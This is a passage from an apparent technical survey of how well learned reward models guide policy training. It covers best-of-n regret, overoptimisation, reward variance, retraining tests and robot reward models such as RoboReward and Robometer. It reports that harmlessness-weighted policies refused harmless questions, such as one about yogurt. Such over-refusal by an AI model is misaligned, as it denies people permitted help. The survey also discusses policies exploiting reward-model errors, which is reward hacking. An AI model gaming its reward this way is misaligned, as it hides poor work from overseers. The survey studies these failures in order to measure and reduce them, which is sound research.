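Suppose the worthless responses make up 1% of responses at the start and score one point more than the others, which all score the same. At this optimum, a $\beta$ of 0.5 raises their share to 7%, a $\beta$ of 0.2 to 60%, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 to more than 99%. Training often stops before reaching the optimum, which also limits the damage.

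### Error and regret

Theorists call the loss from such errors regret, defined as the true reward of a good comparison policy minus that of the trained policy. A low average error does not guarantee low regret, because the average is taken over the starting policy's responses and optimisation changes which responses the policy produces.

For best-of-n sampling, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the two quantities are related. They define a reward model's error on a prompt as the average squared difference between its score $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$:

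$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{start}}}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was before. It follows, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that the average error on the selected responses is at most $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$. Sixteen samples can therefore multiply the typical error by four, and 400 samples by 20. But more samples also make it likelier that a really good response is among the candidates. The bound on regret contains both effects (constants and a logarithmic factor are left out here):

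$$\text{Regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R_{\max}\, C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The coverage coefficient $C$ is large when the starting policy rarely gives the responses that the comparison policy favours. For example, if the comparison policy always gives the same answer and the starting policy gives that answer 2% of the time, $C$ is 50. As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases, which produces the same rise and fall as in the table.

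Huang and colleagues also proved that on some problems regret does grow at the rate given by the second term, so a tighter proof could not remove it. They propose a selection rule that limits how strongly high scores can shift the choice of response. Its guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, best-of-n sampling with one public reward model first raised accuracy and then lowered it as $n$ grew, while the new rule avoided the decline.

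In these results, $\varepsilon$ is the error on a single prompt. A small error on familiar tasks therefore does not bound regret on a new task, unless developers have another reason to think the error is similar there.

The results are more encouraging under a different definition of success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a reward model by how often it orders pairs differently from the true reward, and a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the starting policy. By these measures, best-of-n sampling is optimal if developers choose $n$ well, although too large an $n$ still leads the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

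This result supports using pairwise accuracy, but under conditions that are hard to meet in case 3. The pairs have to come from the policy developers will sample, and choosing $n$ well requires some measure of success on the new task. Like pairwise accuracy, a win rate gives no extra weight to serious failures. Sriraman and Block show that low pairwise error does not guarantee low regret when regret is measured in average true reward.

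### Overoptimisation under a change of prompts

The standard experiment on this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). It uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimises a policy against a smaller "proxy" reward model. The proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then falls. This decline is called overoptimisation.

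These experiments usually take the policy's prompts from the same collection as the reward model's training data. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested prompts from a different collection. They trained reward models on Skywork80K, a collection of preference pairs, and optimised a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts from Unified-Feedback. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They used both best-of-n sampling, with up to 405 responses, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

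Changing the prompts did not always make results worse. One reward model used Yang and colleagues' method of regularising hidden states. With its 2-billion-parameter version, the gold score under PPO rose and then fell on matching prompts but increased on mismatched ones. Under best-of-n sampling, it levelled off on matching prompts and declined on mismatched ones. ODIN, which learns separate rewards for quality and length, gave a modest improvement on mismatched prompts under best-of-n sampling but a decline under PPO. Removing the length shortcut was therefore not enough to prevent a decline under PPO, and success with one optimisation method did not carry over to the other.

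Zhang and colleagues' own method trains two linear layers on the same hidden representation. One learns from preference pairs, and the other predicts people's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} + \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}(x,y) - \mathbf{a}(x,y) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of ratings and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ the predicted list. The idea is that a response which gains on one attribute by cheating will usually lose on another, and the shared representation passes this information to the layer trained on pairs. With this method, the gold score rose steadily under both PPO and best-of-n sampling, on matching and mismatched prompts. Training two separate reward models and averaging their scores worked well under PPO, but did worse than an ordinary reward model in best-of-n sampling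 because the model trained on ratings was weak.

According to a theorem in the paper, a high score from the first layer guarantees a minimum average score from the second. But both scores come from the same reward model, and the theorem doesn't relate either one to human judgement, so both layers could still overrate a response.

Results with larger reward models also weaken the case for a general failure under distribution shift. When Zhang and colleagues built reward models on Mistral 7B, neither the ordinary model nor the one with regularised hidden states showed clear overoptimisation on mismatched prompts. The comparison between matching and mismatched prompts is also confounded by differences in training data. The reward models for matching prompts were trained on 20,000 pairs, and those for mismatched prompts on about 80,000 pairs from a different collection. The experiment changes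 the source of the prompts but does not hold out any task family.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving good and bad responses almost the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this failure through reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary among a policy's own responses to one prompt:

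$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the variance. Squeezing the scores together reduces the variance but doesn't change the ranking, so the accuracy stays the same.

A policy with only two possible responses shows why this matters. Let it give the better response with probability $p$, and let that response score $\Delta$ points more than the other. If training adjusts the log-odds of the better response, the slope of the average reward is

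$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

and the reward variance is $p(1-p)\,\Delta^2$. A reward model with a $\Delta$ of 1 and another with a $\Delta$ of 0.01 both rank every pair correctly, but the slope for the second is 100 times smaller, so learning takes about 100 times as long. A KL penalty makes the problem permanent. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of the better response can rise by a factor of at most $e^{0.01/0.1}$, or about 1.1, however long training lasts.

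Developers could multiply all the scores by 100, but this works only if the scores are equally compressed on every task. A reward model that separates responses clearly on familiar tasks but barely on a new one would need a larger multiplier for the new task.

Razin and colleagues proved that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps. Two further theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. In that setting, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model scores a single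 good response much higher than the rest. Which of two reward models gives faster training can also depend on the starting policy.

To test this with real language models, the researchers treated a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models with different mixtures of two kinds of pairs. One kind came from the policy that they would later train (a 2.8-billion-parameter model), and the other from the UltraFeedback dataset, with responses by other models. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table gives four of the six, with all scores brought to a common scale:

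| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across all six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover six reward models, one of them artificial, and Razin and colleagues note that higher accuracy does not always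 go with a smaller gain. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because the true reward stops rising sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

The reward model in the third row was right on 76.2% of pairs from the dataset but on only 58.7% of pairs from the policy it was used to train. Developers who tested it on other models' responses would have overestimated its accuracy on that policy's responses by 17.5 points. They can avoid this error by sampling responses from the starting policy on the held-out task and labelling pairs of them. They can also use the same samples to measure the reward variance, which requires no labels.

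### Whether benchmark scores predict policy quality

If a reward model's value depends on the policy, a single benchmark score can't fully predict how good the resulting policy will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Malik and colleagues checked their newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling. They had an 8-billion-parameter policy generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, which covered skills including mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions, and used 113 reward models to choose among the responses. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of their choices. The reward models ranged from poor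 to excellent, which tends to raise a correlation, so the figure is less useful for choosing between two strong ones.

RewardBench 2 used PPO to train the same starting policy against 17 reward models and evaluated the results on nine benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3, and the best PPO policy scored higher still. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores were associated with weaker policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

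This holds only for reward models that started from the same model as the policy. Results dropped sharply when the two started from different models, even though both descended from Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy, and a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. A possible explanation, from Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses but similar scores to another's. The benchmark still predicted results well for best-of-n sampling, where low variance in the scores does no harm as long as the ranking is right.

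Reward models trained only on Skywork data also did significantly worse when the policy was trained on prompts from the Tulu 3 collection. This test is closer to case 3, and its benchmarks measured success independently of any reward model. But the two collections differ in more than their tasks, so the drop can't be attributed to new tasks alone.

The PPO results also don't show any later decline from overoptimisation, because Malik and colleagues report only the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model across a range of settings. They chose that checkpoint using the same benchmarks that supplied the final score. Developers who train on a new task without an independent score would not know when to stop. Malik and colleagues advise them to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

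### Retraining as a test

A stronger test of a reward model is to freeze it, train new policies against it and measure how well they do the task. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used this test on agents in simulated environments. When developers keep collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, a good final policy doesn't prove that the reward model has learned the task, because the policy may have succeeded only because new comparisons corrected the reward model along the way.

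The researchers generated the comparisons from a known true reward so they could grade every policy exactly. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged body learns to run, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new policies from random weights against each one. Training the original policies for longer improved them but made the new policies worse.

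McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons are the cause, because a skilled policy produces mostly good clips. The reward model would then learn little about what separates mediocre behaviour from bad, and an untrained policy needs that information to start improving. The effect did not appear clearly in their smaller environments.

Another failure is easier to see in one of the smaller environments, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy seldom left that room, so the reward model had little data on the outer one and sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging hardly affected the original policies,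 so evaluating only those would have missed the benefit.

These experiments retrain on the task that the reward model already knows. In case 3, the new policies practise a held-out task instead. For a language model, "new" means a fresh copy of the starting model, which can already write passable answers. The beginner's problem may therefore be milder, but rare overrated responses remain a danger. A full test could run as follows:

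1. Developers freeze the reward model and the training settings, which they have chosen on development tasks.
2. They train several policies on practice instances of the held-out task, with different random seeds and no reward except the frozen model's scores. If they intend the reward model for general use, they repeat this with a second starting model.
3. They train a comparison policy for the same length of time on the independent score itself, if a program can compute it.
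4. They grade the starting model and all the finished policies on further instances of the held-out task, using the independent score.

Suppose the starting model succeeds 40% of the time, the policies trained on the reward model 52% and the comparison policy 64%. Training on the reward model has then produced half the gain that the comparison policy achieved with the same amount of training. A policy trained on a reward model can also do better than the comparison policy. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, some imperfect reward models gave better results than the true reward during the first few passes through the prompts.

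If the reward model's scores rise but success does not, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the reward model. If neither changes, the scores may vary too little for the policy to learn from them, or the task may be too hard for the training budget. The comparison policy helps to tell these apart, since it should improve if the scores are the problem but not if the task is too hard. The report should also include results for each seed. In the two-room environment, an average would have hidden that some policies succeeded and others failed almost completely.

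A good result in a retraining test may not hold for policies that are optimised more than those in the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on flawed reward functions that had been repaired using feedback. The new policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training went on for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. On a held-out task, developers can also train one policy well past the planned stopping point to find out how much longer training can continue before performance deteriorates.

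### A second reward model as the judge

Human checks are expensive, and many tasks have no program that can measure success, so researchers often grade policies with a second reward model that was not used in training. Both Zhang and colleagues and Razin and colleagues use gold models this way in their experiments.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, a method for training one language model to balance several aims according to weights in the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". The researchers used reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. They trained policies with MAESTRO and several other methods, then scored the policies' responses with these reward models and again with different ones.

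When the weights favoured harmlessness, the policies trained on HH-RLHF prompts refused to answer even harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but the second model gave them low scores. Every method had this flaw, so comparing the methods under the original reward model could not have revealed it.

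The second model exposed the error because it didn't make the same one. Adding more reward models would not have helped if the test had used only BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests. Refusing is usually right there, so a reward model that favours all refusals looks the same as one that recognises danger. The yogurt refusals are also an easy example among the four cases, because the reward model had trained on the same collection as the policy.

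When two reward models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Anyone can see that a question about yogurt is harmless, so refusing to answer it is clearly a failure. On an unfamiliar task, such as advice on handling an industrial chemical, a refusal might be a failure or good judgement, and developers would need an expert to decide.

Agreement between the two reward models can also mislead. Training pushes the policy towards responses that the first model overrates, and the more of those errors the second model shares, the more exploits will look like real improvements. Shared errors are more likely when both models learned from the same comparisons or started from the same language model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gold model and the larger proxy models were all versions of Mistral 7B, so shared errors could partly explain why no clear overoptimisation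 appeared.

A second reward model still helps developers decide which responses people should check. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, MAESTRO stayed ahead when a second reward model scored the responses, while the results of a rival method, Rewards-in-Context, collapsed. On a new task, people can check the responses on which the two reward models disagree most. They also need to check a random sample of the responses that both models score highly, because only that check can reveal errors the models share.

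## Robot reward models, from held-out scores to trained policies

Robots are good subjects for testing the whole chain from held-out scores to trained policies, because it is easier to agree on whether a robot has opened a drawer than on whether a summary is good. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, learned a reward from expert videos of seven Meta-World tasks and reported that it also guided agents on other tasks. However, their reward included the simulator's own success signal and a bonus for novelty, so the result can't be attributed to the learned part alone. Two studies from 2026 went further by scoring reward models on held-out data and then using them to train policies for real robots in new scenes.

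### RoboReward: new descriptions, familiar robots

The models in *RoboReward* watch a whole attempt and grade its final state from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, and a 5 means the attempt meets every requirement. The researchers chose five grades after a simulation experiment in which policies learned much more slowly from a learned pass-or-fail reward than from a learned measure of progress.

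Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot demonstrations from many laboratories. The demonstrations used here were all successful, so each starts with a grade of 5. The other videos come from RoboArena, where people scored real attempts by robot policies, including many failures. To balance the Open X-Embodiment data, the researchers turned successes into failures in two ways. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also kept the instruction but cut the video short, before the robot had finished the task.

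Splitting the data by task description produced 45,072 training examples, 6,232 for choosing a checkpoint and 2,831 for the final test, known as RoboRewardBench. A person checked each test label against the video, and the researchers discarded any that were wrong. But all 23 data sources in the test also supplied training examples, so the test used new task descriptions with robots and laboratories the reward model had already seen.

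The 8-billion-parameter model had a mean absolute error of 0.665 grades, down from 0.892 before this training. The best commercial model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini from August 2025, had an error of 0.691. GPT-5 mini had helped create and filter the labels, which may have given it an advantage over other commercial models.

The overall error weights each source equally, so RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test videos but counts for only one twenty-third of the result. If every video counted equally, the errors would be about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, which would widen RoboReward 8B's lead. But RoboReward 8B had the lower error on only 11 of the 23 sources, so a developer with one particular robot could reasonably choose either model.

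Its error ranged from 0.100 on a set of pick-and-place videos from San Diego to 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot in Tokyo. Training lowered the error on 19 sources, left it unchanged on one and raised it on three. The error rose from 1.085 to 1.394 on the two-armed robot and from 0.700 to 1.200 on a set of household tasks called Austin VIOLA. These two sources had only 161 and 167 training examples, compared with 2,384 for the San Diego set. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the error on another source with 97 examples fell from 1.423 to 0.493.

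### What the artificial failures taught

The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with parts of the data removed:

| Training data | Error over all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original language model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Real attempts and successful demonstrations only | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos (full data) | 0.845 | 0.806 |

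Without artificial failures, the model did worse overall than before any training, probably because every training video from outside RoboArena then had a grade of 5. The model could fit these videos by giving the top grade to anything that looked like them, and would then overrate the failed attempts in the test. RoboArena has failures of its own, so removing the artificial ones made almost no difference there (0.797 against 0.806).

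*RoboReward* concludes that real failures from a single type of robot are not enough for broad generalisation. The evidence is narrower than it seems because, outside RoboArena, the test failures were made with the same two procedures as the artificial failures in training. The drop from 1.450 to 0.845 therefore shows that the model learned to recognise changed instructions and shortened videos on many robots. The artificial examples brought no measurable benefit on the real failures in this test, and real failures are the only kind a policy will produce. Testing on real failures from other robots would show whether the artificial examples help with those.

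### From a lower error to a better policy

The researchers used three simulated robot-arm tasks from Robomimic to test whether a lower reward-model error leads to a better policy. They took an untrained reward model and others from several stages of training, measured each model's error on held-out episodes, and used each model to train policies. Reward accuracy and the policies' success had a correlation of 0.83. The held-out episodes were new instances of the tasks the reward models had trained on, so this is a case 1 result. The wide range of models may also have raised the correlation, as with RewardBench 2.

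The test on a real robot is closer to case 3. A WidowX, a small and inexpensive robot arm, had two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling open a drawer. Its starting policy had learned from demonstrations on the same type of arm. The researchers then trained it with one of three rewards: a person's judgement of success or failure, grades from RoboReward 8B, or grades from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots. They ran each trained policy 20 times on each task.

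| Reward used in training | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdict | 75% | 90% |

Training with RoboReward 8B's rewards produced 64% of the gain from human rewards on the first task and 88% on the second. Neither task was in the model's training data, but the data contained 3,826 examples from a WidowX collection that includes drawer opening. The data covered the arm and the kind of movement, but not the monkey, the towel or the scene.

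Gemini's mistakes show how a reward model can mislead a policy. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When asked to describe the first video, it recognised the objects correctly but described how such an attempt usually ends, with the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, neither of which the video clearly shows.

### Robometer: learning from failed attempts

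Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, took a different approach to the shortage of failures. Nobody can easily say how far a failed attempt had got at each moment, but it is usually clear that a successful attempt was better. They therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Robometer, on three losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

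The progress loss uses mainly successful demonstrations. If a video has $T$ frames, the model should predict progress of $t/T$ at frame $t$, which is 0.5 halfway through a success. The preference loss trains the model to predict which of two videos better follows the instruction. The pairs can be a success and a failure, attempts at two different tasks, or a video and a copy that partly runs backwards. The success loss trains the model to recognise when a task is finished. Every video is cut down to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a shortcut.

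During policy training, the reward is Robometer's progress estimate for a single video, not its preference prediction, so training on comparisons can help only by changing the layers that both predictions share. Liang and colleagues also tried the more usual Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each video separately. With that loss, Kendall's tau between the final rewards and the true order of attempts was 0.33 on their main test set, compared with 0.64 when the model took both videos as input together.

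Robometer's training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including RoboReward's training set. Earlier test sets usually shared robots, camera angles or scenes with the training data, so Liang and colleagues collected a new one at three institutions. They report 976 trajectories, but the robot recordings they itemise add up to 571. The set covers six embodiments, counting human hands, and three are absent from Robometer's training data.

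These results are for the new test set:

| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's tau) | Average lead of successes over failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full model, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time barely distinguishes the three models, because it uses only successful videos and the progress loss directly trains models to do well on it. The ranking test compares the final rewards of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. If there were no ties, the lowest and highest taus would correspond to ranking about 66% and 82% of pairs correctly. A developer who looked only at the first column would have picked a reward model that gives failures almost the same reward as successes.

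Even the correlation with time can be low on a new robot. On a two-armed Trossen robot absent from training, it was 0.20 for the progress-only model and 0.91 for the full one. The low score has little effect on the average of 0.93 because few of the recordings came from that robot.

### Comparing the two reward models

On the same test set, the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model had a tau of 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when trained on its own larger dataset, so the data accounts for more of the lead than the training method. The extra data improved the ranking on four of the six sets of recordings and worsened it on the other two. Part of Robometer's lead may also come from ties, which lower this version of tau and occur when RoboReward gives two recordings the same one of its five grades.

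The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model outperformed the smaller one on only one of the two benchmarks. On RoboRewardBench, its error was much lower (0.665 against 0.845). On the recordings from the three institutions, it ranked attempts slightly worse, with a tau of 0.47 against 0.50. The second test used different laboratories, naturally produced failures and another measure, and it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

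Robometer's own scores still leave a lot of room for improvement. Liang and colleagues tested it on RoboFAC, a collection of mostly simulated failures and corrections. It had a tau of 0.44 without further training. Fine-tuning on RoboFAC raised this to 0.80, which serves as an upper reference point.

### Robometer on new simulated and real tasks

Liang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of transfer on LIBERO, the simulated tasks on which policies can score highly by repeating memorised movements. They trained reward models on four of its suites, using 1,709 successful demonstrations and, for the full model, 1,929 failures. On the fifth suite, LIBERO-90, tau was 0.63 when they trained on progress alone, 0.74 when they added preferences and 0.92 when they also added failures. These scores are higher than on real robots, but the test is easier. The simulator stays the same, and the researchers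 produced failures the same way in every suite, by adding random noise to the movements of successful demonstrations.

They also trained new policies from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five random seeds for each reward. This is a case 3 test, with a comparison policy trained on the simulator's success signal. Policies trained with the full reward model learned two to four times as fast as the comparison policy, and also faster than those trained with the two weaker reward models. The researchers chose tasks on which the success signal alone eventually leads to almost 100% success, so the result doesn't show that the reward model can teach a task that a policy couldn't learn without it.

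The real-robot experiments started from π0, a general-purpose policy, and used a Franka arm, a type well represented in the training data of both reward models. In the first task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. Training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, and training with RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model raised it to 55%. In the second task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. Training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while training with RoboReward left it at 20%. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

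The experiments also used the reward models to detect when the robot had succeeded. On the bowl task, RoboReward signalled success 51 times during training, and 45 of those signals were wrong, often because the robot had picked up some other object. Robometer signalled success 18 times and was always right. On the corn task, RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the cob landed near the pot, so the robot moved on to the lid and never learned to aim better.

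The mean error reveals little about this. The smaller RoboReward model has a mean error of 0.845 grades on its own benchmark. A model could have that error by being one grade off on 85% of videos, or by confusing complete failure with complete success on 21% and grading the rest perfectly. The second model would be far more dangerous as a reward. A benchmark for policy training should therefore also report how often failed attempts receive the highest grade.

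The comparison is a fair test of two complete systems, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the rewards. Robometer has a separate output for success, whereas RoboReward's grade of 5 had to serve the same purpose. If a person had decided when each attempt succeeded, the gap between the policies might have been smaller.

### What counts as unseen

"Unseen" means different things in the two studies. The task descriptions in RoboRewardBench are all new, but the robots and laboratories are the same as in training. The recordings in the test set from the three institutions are all new, often with new scenes or robots, but the kinds of task may not be new. For example, the test set includes folding towels and opening drawers, and Robometer's training data include a large collection in which robots fold things and open drawers. A good score on one test doesn't imply a good score on the other, and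 neither test holds out a whole task family.

*Rewarding DINO* tests two other degrees of novelty with a small model trained on 24 simulated tasks. Rewording the instructions lowered its pairwise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Changing the goal in a familiar setting lowered it much more, from 93% on opening a drawer, which was a training task, to 51% on closing one, about the same as guessing. Tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47.

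The paper's explanation is that the simulator's reward for closing a drawer is almost all-or-nothing. It stays near zero during random movements, so there is hardly any true order for the model to recover. This fits the fall in tau better than the fall in accuracy, because the accuracy measure leaves out pairs with nearly equal rewards. The ranking held up better on expert attempts, with a tau of 0.72 for closing against 0.94 for opening. Evidently some of what the model had learned about drawers carried over, but a policy learning from scratch begins with movements more like the random ones. The researchers trained policies only on eight tasks that the reward model had been trained on, so the effect on a policy remains untested.

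Long tasks that combine several skills are another form of novelty. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, studied a simulated robot that has to search a house for an object and pick it up. They trained no reward model. A language model divides the task into steps, and a second model, which can interpret images, estimates the robot's progress $p_t$ through them. The robot earns a reward only when it passes its previous best:

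$$R_t = \max(p_1,\dots,p_{t+1}) - \max(p_1,\dots,p_t)$$

One falsely high progress estimate can distort the rewards that follow. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, the robot earns 0.8 points for the mistaken 0.9, then nothing until an estimate exceeds 0.9. The researchers therefore compare each estimate with its neighbours and discard isolated peaks.

This method raised success by up to 56 percentage points over the starting policy. Compared with earlier ways of fine-tuning the policy, it gained up to 5 points on familiar tasks and up to 10 on unfamiliar ones. These gains are little evidence of whether a learned reward transfers, because the progress estimates were used only to prepare the value function, which predicts future reward, during the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps. After that, the policy learned from the simulator's true success signal and a bonus for being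 confident in its own actions. According to Yong and colleagues, the progress estimates mainly made the robot more efficient, while the confidence bonus raised success more, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

### Conclusions that survive so few tasks

The evidence from trained policies comes from very few tasks. *RoboReward* tests policies on two real-robot tasks. Robometer was tested on the bowl, the corn and the two simulated LIBERO tasks, along with a handful of smaller experiments. In two of the smaller tasks, policies learned from a fixed set of recordings on a robot that was new to the reward model. The success rate with Robometer's rewards averaged 2.4 times that of the best alternative, although these results use the best checkpoint for each reward.

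With 20 trials, each one accounts for 5 percentage points, so the gap between human rewards and RoboReward on the drawer task is two trials. The trials measure only how reliably a finished policy works, and neither study reports how much real-robot results would vary if training were repeated.

Some findings hold up anyway. A reward model can be used to train a real robot in a scene that was not in the reward model's training data. Successes in 20 trials rose from 2 to 16 in one case and from 4 to 17 in another, which is too much to be chance variation between trials. One clear example is enough to show that this is possible. The claim that false reports of success do harm is also well supported, because the researchers counted the false reports and saw the resulting behaviour. The evidence that a reward model needs failed attempts in its training data comes from reward scores on hundreds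 of recordings, so it doesn't depend on the policies. When Liang and colleagues added failures to the training data, the ranking improved on all six sets.

The evidence for claims about typical performance is much weaker. RoboReward achieved 64% of the human reward's gain on the monkey task and 88% on the drawer task, but averaging the two would not usefully predict the result on a third task. Robometer beat RoboReward on both online tasks, but Robometer's developers chose those tasks and compared it with the smaller RoboReward model.

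It is also unclear how well a held-out score predicts a policy's success on a new task. The correlation of 0.83 comes from tasks the reward models had already seen. On the WidowX arm, the reward model with the lower benchmark error produced the better policies, but with only two reward models, the policies' ranking on any one task would match the benchmark ranking half the time by chance. A proper estimate would need several reward models and many more new tasks, with policies trained for each combination of reward model and task.

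## How fine-tuned policies perform on tasks absent from training

In the robot experiments, the researchers tested each policy on tasks it had practised, but people often give a finished policy a task it has never practised. This is case 2 if the reward model covered the task and case 4 if it didn't. Many studies of this kind of transfer use programmed rewards, such as a check that an agent bought the right product. A programmed reward makes few mistakes on the training tasks, so a failure on a new task mainly reflects what the policy learned. With a reward learned from preferences, errors in the reward may also have shaped the policy.

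The generalisation gap doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped on the unseen tasks. A second measure, the transfer gain, does:

$$\text{Transfer gain} = \text{score}_{\text{unseen}}(\text{fine-tuned policy}) - \text{score}_{\text{unseen}}(\text{starting model})$$

Both scores come from the same tasks, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the unseen tasks are harder than the training tasks.

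### Preference-trained policies on new inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the classic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate good answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. They then improved on it with a reward model trained on human preferences, using either best-of-16 sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's output beat a reference answer.

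For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues repeated Stiennon and colleagues' shift from Reddit posts to news articles. Best-of-16 sampling won most often on both, followed by PPO and then supervised fine-tuning. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model ranked 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs correctly. Since labellers also agree less often on news, Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model hardly deteriorated. They attribute the drop in best-of-16 sampling to the supervised model that wrote the candidates, because a failing reward model should have caused an additional drop.

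For instruction following, "Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" tested publicly released models trained with human preferences on two new sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval, a mixture of prompts from public datasets, the gap between performance on the training distribution and on the new prompts was about the same for every method. On prompts that asked for several steps in sequence, which were the hardest shift, the PPO policy lost much less performance than the supervised one. This was the only test where reinforcement learning had a clearly smaller gap, although it scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on every test. In the paper's summarisation experiments, reinforcement learning also made the summaries of any one post much less varied, and a stronger KL penalty didn't restore the variety.

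### Similar transfer, very different gaps

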